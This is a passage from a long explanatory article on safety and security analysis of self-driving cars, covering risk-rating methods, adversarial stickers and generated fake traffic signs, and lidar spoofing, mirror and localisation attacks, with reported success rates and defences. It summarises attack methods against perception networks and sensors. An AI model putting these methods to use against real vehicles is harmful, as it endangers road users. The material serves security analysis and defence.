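| Plausibility | An attacker adds an object that makes no sense in the scene | Low: detectable if monitored | Medium |
| Robustness | An attacker places a specially made object in the scene | Medium: physical access | High |
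| Robustness | An attacker adds manipulated images to the training data | High: easy injection | High |
| Robustness | A sticker on a vehicle makes the network see an empty road | Medium: needs physical proximity | High |

Only four of the nine reasons describe how hard the attack is to carry out: "hard to exploit", "physical access", "easy injection" and "needs physical proximity". The other five describe the network, the monitoring around it or the frequency of the input.

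The safety ratings are inconsistent about whether the car has a driver. Pavlitska and colleagues rate implausible outputs C2 for controllability because a driver may regain control, but they rate adversarial inputs C3 because a car at Level 4 or above has no driver to fall back on. Their finding that implausible outputs matter relatively little for safety may therefore depend partly on assuming a driver.

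### The sticker and the unseen object

Both methods can analyse the sticker that hides a vehicle. A safety engineer would reason that a crash into the vehicle ahead could kill someone, that cars follow other vehicles all the time, and that nobody in a driverless car can brake instead. This reasoning does not depend on how many people put stickers on vehicles, because exposure concerns only the driving situation. It would be the same if dirt on the other vehicle had caused the error.

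A security engineer assesses what the attacker needs. In the five-factor table, designing the pattern might take an expert (6 points) up to a month (4) with restricted knowledge of the network (3). The attacker can put the sticker on their own van, so opportunity is easy (1), and a printer is standard equipment (0). These illustrative scores add up to 14, the lowest total rated as medium feasibility, which is the level Pavlitska and colleagues chose. The safety and security analyses also lead to similar work. The safety goal is a network that resists adversarial manipulation, and the security treatment includes training the network on adversarial examples.

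The unseen object is harder to fit. On the safety side, the hazard is that the network fails to detect something in unfamiliar conditions and the car crashes. On the security side, Pavlitska and colleagues first describe an attacker who deliberately puts a previously unseen object in front of the car. But when they rate the threat, they leave out the attacker and describe only an unseen object that makes the network fail. They rate its feasibility as medium because it is a "rare input". Feasibility is supposed to measure an attacker's effort, though, and an object's rarity on ordinary roads doesn't affect how much effort it takes to put one there.

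The rating goes up when the scenario includes an attacker again. Ghosh (2024) discusses a similar case in *Cyber-physical Security Analysis of Teleoperated Autonomous Road Vehicles*, and judges that a layman could place an object, or put tape on a traffic sign, within a day, using public knowledge and no special equipment, and with unlimited opportunity. All five factors score 0, so feasibility is high. If the impact is severe, the standard's example matrix gives a risk of 5, compared with 4 for medium feasibility.

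The attack scale does not work when there is no attacker. Nobody needs time, expertise, inside knowledge, a good opportunity or equipment for a mattress to fall off a lorry, so the total is 0 and feasibility is rated high. A landslide and a piano dropping from a crane also score 0. The scale would rate every accident as easy, so an engineer using it could not tell an object that the fleet meets every day from one it meets once in a century.

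The confusion does little damage in this table, because the unseen object is rated a high risk anyway. It could do more harm when a team updates its ratings. If new driving data showed that such objects were ten times rarer than the team had thought, a team that treats rarity as low feasibility would lower its security risk rating, even though the attack would be as easy as before. The mistake also tends to favour the attacker, since a network is likely to perform worst on objects that were rare in its training data.

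### Where rarity belongs

In safety analysis, the exposure rating should reflect how often a condition occurs naturally. *SAFARI* (2026), a benchmark for hazard analyses written with the help of language models, includes a simple rule that assigns E4 to urban roads and highways and E3 to parking, then lowers the rating by one step for bad weather or poor visibility. Combined with similar rules for severity and controllability, this rule reproduces the benchmark's integrity levels poorly, scoring 0.17 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The best language model, GPT-5.5, scores 0.26.

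Exposure classes are also too coarse for odd objects. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), a method for analysing the safety of AI-based driving systems, splits the probability of a hazardous scenario into two parts:

P(hazardous scenario) = P(condition) × P(hazardous behaviour | condition)

The condition might be an object in the car's lane that it must avoid, and the hazardous behaviour might be failing to brake. In an invented example, a car meets such an object once every 10,000 kilometres. One in 100 of these objects is of an unfamiliar kind, and the car fails to brake for one in five of those. If it always brakes for familiar objects, it fails to brake for one object in 500, or once every 5 million kilometres.

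Someone who deliberately leaves an unfamiliar object in the lane removes both the 10,000 and the 100 from the calculation, so the next car to arrive has a one in five chance of hitting it. The developer can reduce that chance by improving the network, which helps with both attacks and accidental obstacles such as mattresses, whereas evidence that unfamiliar objects are rare helps only with the accidental ones.

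### Earlier attempts to rate attacks on perception

Ghosh's dissertation, which covers work he and colleagues also published in 2023, proposes a joint safety and security analysis for a classifier that identifies objects in camera images. He adds a sixth factor to the attack feasibility rating, the network's robustness in normal, abnormal and adversarial scenes. In one example, a network scored 65.8% on traffic cones in abnormal scenes. He assumes it has no defence against attacks and gives it 1 point for robustness, while a weakly defended network in another example gets 2. The first network's total is 8, which he labels high feasibility, and the second's is 9, which he labels moderate.

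This is easier to defend than "rare input", because an attacker can exploit a network that is bad at recognising unusual cones even if such cones rarely appear. But Ghosh also says that low robustness lets an attacker succeed with less time, expertise and equipment. Those factors have their own scores, so the same weakness can count twice.

His impact score includes the share of Michigan's crashes in December 2022 that involved each kind of object, which was 2.5% for pedestrians and 75% for animals. These accident frequencies don't indicate whom an attacker would choose to harm, and they hardly affect the result. As printed, the formula multiplies the share by a severity score, then adds a recovery time in months and a financial loss in millions of dollars. For pedestrians, the product is 0.03 and the total is about 265, although he says the scale runs from 0 to 3.

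Ghosh presents his figures as examples, and some need correcting. He scores an attack that creates false reflections in the camera lens at 34 points, which is "very low" feasibility by his own thresholds, but he labels it medium. With that label, his formula gives a risk of 4 instead of 1 when the damage is severe.

Grosse and Alahi (2024) took a broader approach in *A qualitative AI security risk assessment of autonomous vehicles*. They reviewed more than 170 papers on attacks such as adversarial examples and backdoors (hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model). They assessed each attack's severity and "exposure", a term they applied to attacks rather than driving situations. Pavlitska and colleagues note that this was not a complete TARA. Grosse and Alahi's main criticism concerns the evidence available for such an analysis, and they call for more realistic security evaluations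 and more studies of whole systems.

### Starting from the unsafe action

Another way to combine safety and security is to start with what the car must not do and leave the ratings until later. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for complex products that rely heavily on software. *Applying systems-theoretic process analysis in the context of cooperative driving* (2019) explains that she objected to traditional methods because they treat accidents as chains of failures and try to prevent each failure, which does not help when an accident happens without one.

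Engineers using STPA draw the system as a set of controllers that issue commands and receive feedback. They then check each command for four ways in which it could create a hazard. For the planner's command to brake, these might be:

- The planner does not brake for a pedestrian in the car's path.
- The planner brakes hard on a clear road with a lorry close behind.
- The planner brakes too late.
- The planner releases the brakes before the pedestrian is out of the way.

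In the second step, the engineers look for causes. *UniSTPA* (2025), which applies STPA to automated driving, credits Young and Leveson with STPA-Sec, a security extension that keeps the same framework and adds deliberate causes. The table below applies STPA-Sec to the planner that does not brake for a pedestrian.

| Source of the problem | Without an attacker | With an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Low sun hides the pedestrian | Someone dazzles the camera |
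| Perception | The pedestrian wears a costume unlike anything in the training data | The pedestrian's clothes carry an adversarial pattern |
| Timing | A crowded scene overloads the computer, and the detection arrives late | Someone uses flickering lights to slow perception down |
| Messages | A software fault loses the list of objects | A malicious program sends the planner an empty list |
| Prediction | The model expects the pedestrian to wait at the kerb | Someone has tampered with the model's training data |
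| Planning rules | The planner ignores uncertain detections to avoid needless stops | Someone makes a real pedestrian look just uncertain enough to ignore |

Both kinds of cause violate the same requirement, that the planner must brake whenever a pedestrian is in the car's path. *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (2017) derives requirements in this way for a fully automated vehicle. Its analysis started from the events in a HARA and found 27 unsafe control actions. One resulting requirement is that the driving software must always provide a valid trajectory on a highway.

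A team still has to decide which causes to deal with first, but Ghosh points out that STPA-Sec has no built-in way to rate risk. With the table, engineers can at least rate the two kinds of cause separately, estimating frequency for those without an attacker and feasibility for those with one.

The method depends on identifying separate controllers, which is harder in newer designs. *UniSTPA* notes that earlier studies concentrated on individual modules of conventional driving systems. In an end-to-end system, a single network may turn camera images directly into a path. Engineers can still identify the unsafe action, but they may not be able to tell whether the network failed to detect the pedestrian or detected them and planned badly.

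### What the methods find in practice

Ghosh applied both TARA and STPA-Sec to his object classifier. His TARA lists seven assets, from the camera's view to the classifier's code, and 23 threats. His STPA-Sec analysis gives 27 examples of causes, including paint or tape on an object and light projected onto it. He concludes that STPA-Sec is better at capturing interactions between the car and its surroundings, while TARA is better at rating risk.

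The second conclusion follows from how the methods work, but the first has less support. The counts of 23 and 27 do not show which method found more, because one is of threats to assets and the other of causes of unsafe actions. The same analyst did both analyses, and his TARA also discusses tape on a traffic sign. Whether a TARA covers the street outside may depend mainly on whether the team lists the camera's view as an asset.

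*An STPA-based Approach for Systematic Security Analysis* (2020) summarises another comparison, between STPA-Sec and CHASSIS, a method for assessing safety and security together. In that comparison, STPA-Sec was stronger on how people and organisations affect the system, while CHASSIS focused more on information flows and on what an attacker or careless user might do. This suggests the two would complement each other.

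In *Automating Vehicle SOA Threat Analysis using a Model-Based Methodology*, Dantas, Barner and colleagues (2022) applied the methods one after another to Apollo, an open-source driving system with more than 500,000 lines of code. They used a HARA to identify and rate four hazards, and STPA to find 21 scenarios that could cause them. In one, the planner sends a faulty trajectory and the car brakes too little to avoid a collision. The hazard this scenario could cause gets the strictest integrity level, D.

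The security analysis starts from these scenarios. The team must protect a trajectory's integrity where a wrong trajectory could be dangerous, and availability where a message never arrives. Dantas and colleagues then had a program search a model of Apollo for ways an intruder could cause these scenarios. It found 246 attack paths, none of which anyone tried on a car. Some of the paths led the team to potential attacks that nobody had reported before.

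Each security threat here traces back to a safety scenario, so the team can check that it has considered an attacker for every danger on its list. But the security analysis will leave out any danger that the safety analysis missed. It will also leave out the theft of camera recordings, because that causes no crash.

Neither Ghosh nor Dantas and colleagues had separate teams analyse the same system and compared the results with failures found on the road, so it is unclear how many dangers STPA-Sec would find that a careful TARA would miss.

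## Altered traffic signs, from the laboratory to production cars

A stop sign with stickers on it has become the standard picture of an attack on a self-driving car. It comes from *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), in which Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, filmed it from a moving car and ran the frames through a neural network. The network classified the sign as a 45 mph speed limit in 84.8% of the frames.

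The story spread quickly. Fortune's *Researchers Show How Simple Stickers Could Trick Self-Driving Cars* (2017) described stickers that make the sign read "Love Stop Hate" and mentioned that the researchers had used a demonstration network. UW Security and Privacy Lab's *In London?* (2019) reported that the Science Museum had asked for the sign for its exhibition "Driverless: Who is in Control?". The museum's catalogue entry, Science Museum Group's *US Stop Sign with adversarial examples*, says the researchers designed the stickers to confuse "the computer within an autonomous vehicle", but the experiment used only a smartphone on an ordinary car.

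### What the first experiments assumed

Eykholt and colleagues designed the stickers by computer, searching for a single pattern that would produce a chosen wrong answer across many images of the sign, taken from different distances and angles and in different light. The search could change only sticker-shaped areas of the sign and favoured colours that a printer can reproduce.

Eykholt and colleagues assumed an attacker who cannot touch the car but can alter the sign, and who has white-box knowledge of the network. They defended the white-box assumption by arguing that an attacker might reconstruct a close copy of a car's model by reverse engineering, and that designers of defences should prepare for a powerful opponent. They left open whether the method would work against a network the attacker could not inspect.

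The team attacked two classifiers it had built from public collections of sign images. A classifier names the object in an image already cropped around it, and the researchers did this cropping by hand. When they cropped less carefully, keeping at least most of the sign in view, the first classifier gave a wrong answer 90% of the time and the intended wrong answer 70% of the time. The "Love Stop Hate" design that Fortune picked out was the weakest of their stop-sign attacks, producing the intended answer from 10 of 15 fixed camera positions. The reported drive-by tests used other designs.

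A car needs a detector, which has to find the sign in the whole scene before it can identify it. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that ordinary detectors still found the altered signs. Eykholt and several co-authors replied within two months with new stickers, in *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (2017). With these stickers, the popular detector YOLO found the sign only when the camera was close to it, which they argued would probably be too late to brake. A fuller study, *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), reported that stickers hid the sign from YOLO in 85.0% of frames indoors and 63.5% outdoors. The attacker still had full knowledge of the detector.

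*Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a survey, said that altered signs "can easily deceive" the sign classification of connected and autonomous vehicles. This fairly describes the laboratory classifiers, but tests on production cars gave more mixed results.

### Tests on production cars

The security company McAfee began, like the academics, with stickers designed to fool its own webcam and classifier. It then tried them on two 2016 Teslas whose camera, made by Mobileye, reads speed limits. The cars read a 35 mph sign as 85 mph. The researchers reduced the stickers to one short strip of black tape on the 3, and the camera still read 85. A Tesla with an early version of adaptive cruise control began accelerating towards 85 mph because of the misreading, and the testers braked. A 2020 car with a newer Mobileye camera did not appear to make the mistake, although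 McAfee tested it only briefly.

By the end of this work, the attack no longer needed a computer search. Dirt or peeling paint could also make a 3 look like an 8, so McAfee's attack with tape had revealed a triggering condition that belongs in a SOTIF analysis.

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang et al., 2024) reports the largest test, by a team led by Ningfei Wang at the University of California, Irvine. The team tried three published attacks, including the detector version of Eykholt's stickers, on four production cars. An attacker normally can't see the model inside a commercial car and has to design the stickers against a surrogate, a different model that stands in for it. The team used two surrogates for each attack. They tested one car on both stop signs and speed limit signs and the other three on one type each, which gave five pairings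 of car and sign. They drove each of the 30 combinations of attack, surrogate and pairing three times at 5 mph.

Two of the 30 combinations worked in all three runs, both on the same car, and the other 28 never worked. The overall success rate was therefore 6.67%, while the original papers had reported 51.6%.

Three runs per combination is a small sample. A combination that works half the time has a one in eight chance of failing all three, so some of the 28 may be less harmless than they look. But if many of them worked that often, 84 failures in 84 runs would be extremely unlikely, and the low average is also unlikely to be due to luck. The slow speed is another limitation. A car takes about 11 seconds to cover the last 25 metres to a sign at 5 mph, but less than two at 30 mph, so the camera in the test had many more chances to see the sign than it would have in traffic.

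The university's press release gives a different impression. UC Irvine (2025) announced that stickers can "confuse self-driving vehicles" and quoted Wang as saying that an attacker needs only common software, a computer with a graphics card and a colour printer. In threat-analysis terms, Wang's list covers the attacker's equipment but not the chance that stickers designed on one model will work on another, which was usually low in these tests.

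### Spatial memorisation

Part of the explanation may be what Wang and colleagues call spatial memorisation, which they found in three of the four cars. Once the system detects a sign, it stores the sign's location and keeps reporting the sign until the car has passed, even if the camera loses sight of it. This is useful when a lorry blocks the view, but it also changes what an attacker has to achieve.

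Suppose the system checks for the sign at *n* moments during the approach. To hide a real sign, the attack must succeed at every one of them, because a single detection puts the sign into memory. To fake a sign, it need succeed only once. If *h* is the chance of hiding the sign at a given moment, *f* the chance of faking one, and the moments are independent of each other, then:

P(sign stays hidden) = *h*₁ × *h*₂ × … × *h*ₙ

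P(fake sign is accepted) = 1 − (1 − *f*₁) × (1 − *f*₂) × … × (1 − *f*ₙ)

Over ten moments, an attack that hides the sign with 90% probability at each moment keeps it hidden throughout with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. At the 63.5% that Eykholt's group measured outdoors, the sign would stay hidden throughout about 1% of the time. An attack that fakes a sign needs to succeed only once, so a 50% chance at each moment gets the sign accepted with probability 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9%.

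Laboratory papers usually report the share of frames in which an attack works. For a car that remembers signs it has detected, this number overstates the danger of hidden signs and understates the danger of fake ones. To hide a sign, the attack must work in every frame, and the chance of that can't be higher than the chance in the hardest frame, so it can't be higher than the average. A fake sign only has to fool the car once, and the chance of that is at least the chance in the easiest frame, so it can't be lower than the average. This is true even if the frames aren't independent.

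The size of the gap depends on how independent the frames are, and real frames are not independent. The same sticker in the same light tends to work, or fail, in many consecutive frames. If all ten moments succeeded or failed together, the figures would stay at 90% and 50%. A real approach probably falls between that case and full independence.

A car at 30 mph that brakes steadily at 3 metres per second squared needs about 30 metres to stop. If stickers hide the sign until the car is a few feet away, memory does not help, because the system has no detection to store until it is too late to stop. The formula for hiding should therefore count only the moments before the car would have to start braking.

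Memory also leaves much of Wang's result unexplained. The one car without memory resisted every attack, and the only car that was fooled had it. If memory were the main protection, the car without it should have been the easiest to fool. Four cars are too few to separate the effect of memory from other differences between manufacturers.

Poor transfer between models could explain most of the failures, even if memory played no part. Another team had designed a fake stop sign against one version of YOLO. In later laboratory tests, the sign worked 98.6% of the time on that version but only about 5% of the time, on average, on seven other detectors.

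### Fake signs since 2025

Those figures come from *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with Wang's study. The team used an image generator to make pictures that a detector classifies as a traffic sign but most people do not. Such a picture could appear on a billboard, the back of a van or clothing, so the attacker does not have to touch a real sign.

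Ma and colleagues tested the pictures on production cars from two leading brands. The pictures were meant to make one car detect a 5 km/h speed limit sign and the other a "children crossing" sign. They drove past ten times in each scenario, with the picture either ahead of the car or off to the side, and moved the car away between runs to clear its memory. The false sign appeared on the car's display in 97% of runs.

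This rate is much higher than Wang's 6.67%, but the two numbers measure different things. A run counted as a success if the false sign appeared on the display at all, the "need succeed only once" condition. The new pictures also transferred better between models. The test ended at the display, so it did not show that either car would have slowed down.

Ma and colleagues tested the effect on driving in a simulator. The simulated car stopped for their fake stop sign in all ten runs and never stopped for fakes made by earlier methods. They attribute the difference to detection range. In a separate test on real printed pictures, a detector recognised one of the earlier fakes only from about 15 metres and the new one from 30. One detection may be enough to put a sign on the dashboard, but it can change what the car does only if it comes early enough. Other research, most of it on lidar, examines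 how false detections affect the vehicle's motion.

The pictures were less successful at escaping human notice. Of 121 participants, 21% thought the fake was a real stop sign, compared with 90% for a genuine one, so people usually took it for something other than a sign. Only 41% thought it was likely to appear in daily life. A second experiment suggests why people and detectors disagree. When Ma and colleagues generated stop signs without the word "STOP", 19% of people still recognised them, while the detector recognised them 82% of the time.

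Simpler fake signs had already worked. Cyber@BGU's *Signs from above* describes how a drone projected a speed limit onto a building and a Mobileye unit then notified the driver that the limit had risen from 30 to 90 km/h. The unit gives the driver information but does not control the car.

The evidence on driverless taxis is informal. OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Tricked by Stop Sign T-Shirt in Arizona* (2024) reports that in May 2024 the content creator Jason Carr showed he could stop Waymo's cars by wearing a T-shirt with a stop sign on it. Commenters objected that the cars might have been stopping for a pedestrian. Carscoops reports that he repeated the test from the pavement and a car stopped again. CarExpert's *How a t-shirt stopped this autonomous car in its tracks* adds that the car drove on once he walked away or hid the shirt. The shirt is therefore the likelier cause, but one person's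 videos don't show how many attempts failed.

Much of the work published in 2026 has still not been tested on production cars. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) tests an infrared display on models that classify signs. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tests a defence against Eykholt's original method, using photographs of a speed limit sign taken from 76 centimetres to 4.6 metres away. A car travelling at 30 mph covers 4.6 metres in about a third of a second. Standard models read the altered sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases, and defended models did so in 12.

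### Why not just remove the sign?

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues argued that a motivated attacker who wanted cars to miss a stop sign would cover it with a bag or knock it over, which is easier than designing stickers. This takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light, from any angle and against every model. Most of the field was then studying small changes to images, and one of the coauthors, Ian Goodfellow, had helped to start that research with his earlier papers. The group also warned, six years before Wang's test, that a subtle attack might not transfer to a deployed system.

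Gilmer and colleagues also argued that a self-driving car has to cope with blown-over signs, missing signs and shirts with road signs printed on them, even if nobody attacks it. They doubted the safety value of a model that resists tiny malicious changes but reads ordinary signs less well.

One reply is that human drivers notice a missing sign and somebody reports it. Eykholt and colleagues designed their stickers to look like graffiti, which people see every day and ignore, so an altered sign might stay in place for weeks. Gilmer and colleagues accept that an attacker may benefit from being hard to notice, but they consider this an advantage but not a requirement.

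*SLAP* (2020) offers another reply by considering an attacker who wants to harm a particular vehicle. A permanent sticker would affect every passing car and raise suspicion, so the attacker briefly projects a pattern onto the sign from a distance. A bag over the sign is a poor substitute, since someone would have to put it up and take it down at the right moments. But such an attacker is unusual, and the task is difficult because, against a car with memory, the projection must work from the first moment the camera could detect the sign.

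The objection remains strong for hidden signs. Wang's results further support it, since most of the stickers failed and a bag over the sign would have worked. Fake signs are different, because removing a real sign can't create a fake one. An attacker could hold up a real stop sign, and Carr's T-shirt came close to that, but anyone nearby would see what was happening. People are less likely to notice an attack that uses a picture they take for an advertisement.

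### What a designer can do

Spatial memorisation protects against attacks that hide signs, but it also makes signs easier to fake. Wang told UC Irvine that it made faking a stop sign "much easier than we expected". One compromise is to require several detections before the system accepts a sign. The table shows the effect on the earlier example, with ten independent moments, each with a 90% chance of hiding the sign and a 50% chance of faking one.

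| Detections required | Real sign stays hidden | Fake sign is accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 74% | 98.9% |
| 3 | 93% | 94.5% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 62% |

In this example, the compromise of requiring three detections gives up nearly all the protection against hidden signs and does little to stop fake ones. The right setting depends on how reliable each attack is, which the designer doesn't know, and on how much harm each error does. A missed stop sign can cause a collision at the junction, and a false 5 km/h limit on a motorway can cause a rear-end collision.

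A second source of information can reduce one error without increasing the other. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports a test in which a printed stop sign, designed to fool a detector, did so on a test vehicle at 25 and 20 metres. A second model, which outlines each object in the same camera images, still found the sign, and the disagreement between the two models raised an alarm. But the sign's designers had targeted only the detector. An attacker who knew about both models would try to fool both, which may be easier than fooling two separate sensors because the models share a camera.

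Other checks use facts about the road. A stored map can supply the usual speed limit, which would have exposed the 85 mph reading. Lidar can help show that a "sign" is part of a van or a person. When a stop sign is hidden, the car can look for crossing traffic. Ismail (2026) says in *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*, an article mainly about signs that carry written commands, that a self-driving car that misses a stop sign will still sense cross traffic and brake. That is true only if the car can see the other vehicle in time, and at many junctions a building or a parked lorry blocks the view.

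These checks work equally well whether the cause is a vandal, a storm or a printed T-shirt. They are hardest to apply to temporary signs. A stop sign held by a road worker is, like Carr's, missing from the map and attached to a person, but the car has to obey it.

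## False lidar readings and their path to the vehicle's motion

Lidar can help a self-driving car reject a fake stop sign, but only if the readings are correct. Security researchers have repeatedly made lidars report nonexistent objects and miss real ones. Far fewer experiments have shown what a car would do as a result.

### How a false echo becomes an object

A lidar fires a short pulse of infrared light and times the echo. The distance is

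*d* = *c* × *t* / 2

where *c* is the speed of light and *t* is the time between the pulse and its echo. The division by two is there because the light travels out and back. An echo after 100 nanoseconds means that something is 15 metres away. The sensor repeats the measurement in many directions to build up its cloud of points.

A basic lidar sensor registers light of the right wavelength, whatever its source. If a pulse from another laser arrives 33 nanoseconds after the sensor fires, the sensor records a point 5 metres away, even if the road is empty. A strong false pulse can also override a real echo. If it places the point far away, or closer than the minimum distance the sensor accepts, the real object loses that point. If the object loses enough points, it disappears from the sensor's data.

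A mirror can have the same effects without an attacker's laser. If a pulse travels 10 metres to a mirror, bounces to a wall 4 metres from it and returns by the same route, the sensor records a point 14 metres away in the direction of the mirror. Part of the wall then appears to be 4 metres behind the mirror. Windows, wet roads and glossy car bodies also reflect pulses this way. Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) say in *Seeing is Deceiving* that engineers have usually treated such reflections as measurement noise.

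### From a stationary sensor to a moving car

In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019) found that putting false points into lidar data is not enough to fool a driving system. They measured what a laser could do to a 16-beam Velodyne sensor and tested the results on the perception software of Apollo, an open-source driving system. The false points covered only about 8 degrees of the view, and Apollo's neural network detected no obstacle in any of the simple patterns. The team then used a computer search to find patterns that the network would classify as an obstacle about 5 metres ahead, and about 75% of attempts succeeded. The search needed full access to the network, and the emergency braking that the false obstacle caused took place in Apollo's simulator.

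Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, showed that attackers can create a false vehicle without knowing anything about the detector. They noticed that 60 false points had been enough to create one, although a real vehicle at that distance returns about 2,000. A real vehicle can return very few points when another vehicle hides most of it. The three detectors they studied had learned to accept such sparse outlines, and did so even directly ahead with nothing in the way, where a real vehicle would return many more points. Attackers could therefore imitate a mostly hidden vehicle, and about 80% of these attacks succeeded.

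The same observation led to a defence that checks whether laser pulses pass through a detected car and return from behind it. A solid car blocks the laser, so such a detection is suspect. This check cut the attack's success rate to 5.5%, and a redesigned detector cut it to 2.3%. The check relies on how light behaves, so it should also help when a patch of spray looks like an obstacle.

*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) describes two features of newer lidars that make attacks harder. With randomised timing, the sensor varies when it fires, so an attacker can no longer choose where a false point will appear. With pulse fingerprinting, the sensor gives its own pulses a pattern and rejects echoes that lack it. Manufacturers introduced fingerprinting to stop nearby lidars from accidentally interfering with each other,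 and it also turned out to be a good defence against attacks. A more elaborate pattern would be harder to imitate, but it would need more laser power, which could harm people's eyes.

In measurements presented in 2024, Takami Sato and co-authors found that randomised timing stops attacks that place points precisely, but not a cruder attack that erases points over a wide angle. The cruder attack made five cars undetectable, but it worked only within 10 metres, was not tested on a moving target, and had little effect on sensors with fingerprinting.

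The 2025 study tested whether such attacks work in traffic conditions. No earlier attack in the team's survey had worked on a vehicle moving faster than 5 km/h. Sato and colleagues reached a car's lidar from 110 metres away, at the side of a straight, flat road, while the car drove at 60 km/h. They hid an object from the lidar at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away. A second version of the attack, for sensors with fingerprinting, always worked until the car was 40 metres away, but it required some knowledge of the sensor's scan timing.

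A car doing 60 km/h needs a steady deceleration of about 7 metres per second squared to stop within 20 metres, which is close to the limit on a dry road and leaves no time to react. Stopping within 40 metres takes about 3.5 metres per second squared, which is firm but ordinary braking, so the car may well avoid a hidden object that reappears at that distance.

The high-speed runs measured what the lidar could detect. Sato and colleagues also tried the attack on a vehicle controlled by Autoware, another open-source driving system. The vehicle failed to detect a mock parked car and crashed into it. According to their project page, it was driving at 5 km/h, at night, on a private road, so the evidence that a vehicle under software control will crash comes from a test at walking pace.

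### Wrong positions and reflected obstacles

Many self-driving cars also use lidar to estimate their position. In *SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2025) attacked this function from up to 50 metres away, on a small ground vehicle with a 32-beam Velodyne lidar. They assumed an attacker who knows the vehicle's route, such as a bus route, but not its localisation software. Removing lidar points shifted the estimated position by 4.2 to 8.4 metres, depending on which of three localisation programs the vehicle used. Adding false points shifted it by 2.8 to 4.8 metres, so the paper's headline figure of more than 4.2 metres holds only for removal. Either shift would be serious, because a car touches the lane line after drifting only 0.29 metres on a local road or 0.74 metres on a motorway.

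These are errors in the software's calculated position and do not show how far a car would have left its lane. The vehicle also had no satellite receiver or motion sensor to check the lidar against. The team had limited the lidar's range to 50 metres, which removed distant landmarks and probably made the software easier to mislead. On a car with a satellite receiver, comparing the lidar and satellite positions would reveal a jump of several metres, but the car would need a third source to determine which was wrong.

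The most reusable part of *SLAMSpoof* is a score for how vulnerable each place on a route is. Among buildings, the software can lose the points in one direction and still find its position from the rest, but in open areas most of the useful landmarks may lie on one side. In simulations with one of the programs, removing points caused an average error of about 0.2 metres in the safest places and 8.8 metres in the most vulnerable. A safety engineer could use the same score to find stretches where a parked coach might hide too many landmarks. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) describes a later attack as environment-agnostic, and if that is correct, built-up streets would offer less protection.

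In the mirror experiments, Yahia and colleagues had Autoware, a complete driving system, drive a Kia with a 128-beam Ouster lidar towards mirrors at 8 km/h. Autoware labelled the reflection a car with up to 74% confidence, and the vehicle stopped in every successful attack. In a separate test with the vehicle parked, a mirror hid a traffic cone 4 metres ahead, and the software marked the space as free.

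The false stop led to a rear-end collision only in simulation, where the car behind reacted too late. The real tests used one family of spinning lidars in clear, dry weather. The team also tried a thermal camera, which showed that the spot where the lidar reported a car was no warmer than the surrounding ground. This check is less reliable in hot weather, when real objects and the road are at similar temperatures.

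### Mapping an error's route through the car

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, reviewed 121 papers on cars, ground robots and drones to work out which attacks would affect a vehicle's motion. They describe each attack with a System Error Propagation Graph, a diagram with three kinds of node:

- attacks, such as a laser aimed at the lidar
- errors inside the system, such as a vehicle that does not exist
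- physical effects, such as hard braking or a collision

Each link between nodes has a condition that must hold for the error to pass along it. A link can start from several nodes, so the graph can show that the car misses an object only if both the camera and the lidar miss it.

Six attributes describe the error at each node. Precision is how closely the attacker controls the error, continuity is how well it lasts from one sensor frame to the next, and intensity is how much it stands out from ordinary faults. The other three record whether the targeted vehicle is moving, whether the error changes over time, and how far from the vehicle it appears. Common rules keep the ratings consistent, such as giving an attack that works in fewer than 90% of frames at most a medium rating for continuity. Two experts drew each graph separately and then settled their differences.

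The team's main example is a ghost vehicle created with a laser. On the shortest path, the lidar detector reports a vehicle, the planner receives it as an obstacle, and the car brakes hard. The car brakes hard only if the ghost is close. Creating a ghost less than 5 metres from a modern lidar is difficult, and one further away doesn't require an emergency stop. An attacker could therefore fool the detector in every frame and the car might still drive normally.

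An attacker can also make the car brake without creating a ghost at close range, by making one appear at a medium distance and move. The tracking software, which links detections of the same object over time, gives the ghost a track, and the prediction software extends that track into the future. In an invented example, a car travels at 10 metres per second and a ghost appears in the next lane, 20 metres ahead and 3.5 metres to the side. The ghost drifts towards the car's lane at 2 metres per second, so the software predicts that it will arrive there in 1.75 seconds. By then the car will have covered 17.5 metres and the ghost will be 2.5 metres in front of it, so the planner brakes for the predicted collision.

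The longer path works only if the ghost object moves and persists over several frames. In many cars, the lidar detection must also outweigh the camera image, which shows an empty lane. Sensor fusion of this kind is a common obstacle to attacks, but Zhang and colleagues found that researchers had tested only 4 of 59 attacks on object detection or localisation against a system that used it.

### When tracking and prediction stop an error

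Tracking can also remove an error. Suppose a tracker accepts an object only after detecting it in at least three of the last five frames. If random noise produces a false detection in 5% of frames, independently, the tracker accepts a false object in about 0.1% of five-frame windows. If an attack works in 90% of frames, the tracker accepts a false object in 99% of windows. After accepting an object, the tracker fills in the frames where it wasn't detected, much as some cars do with traffic signs.

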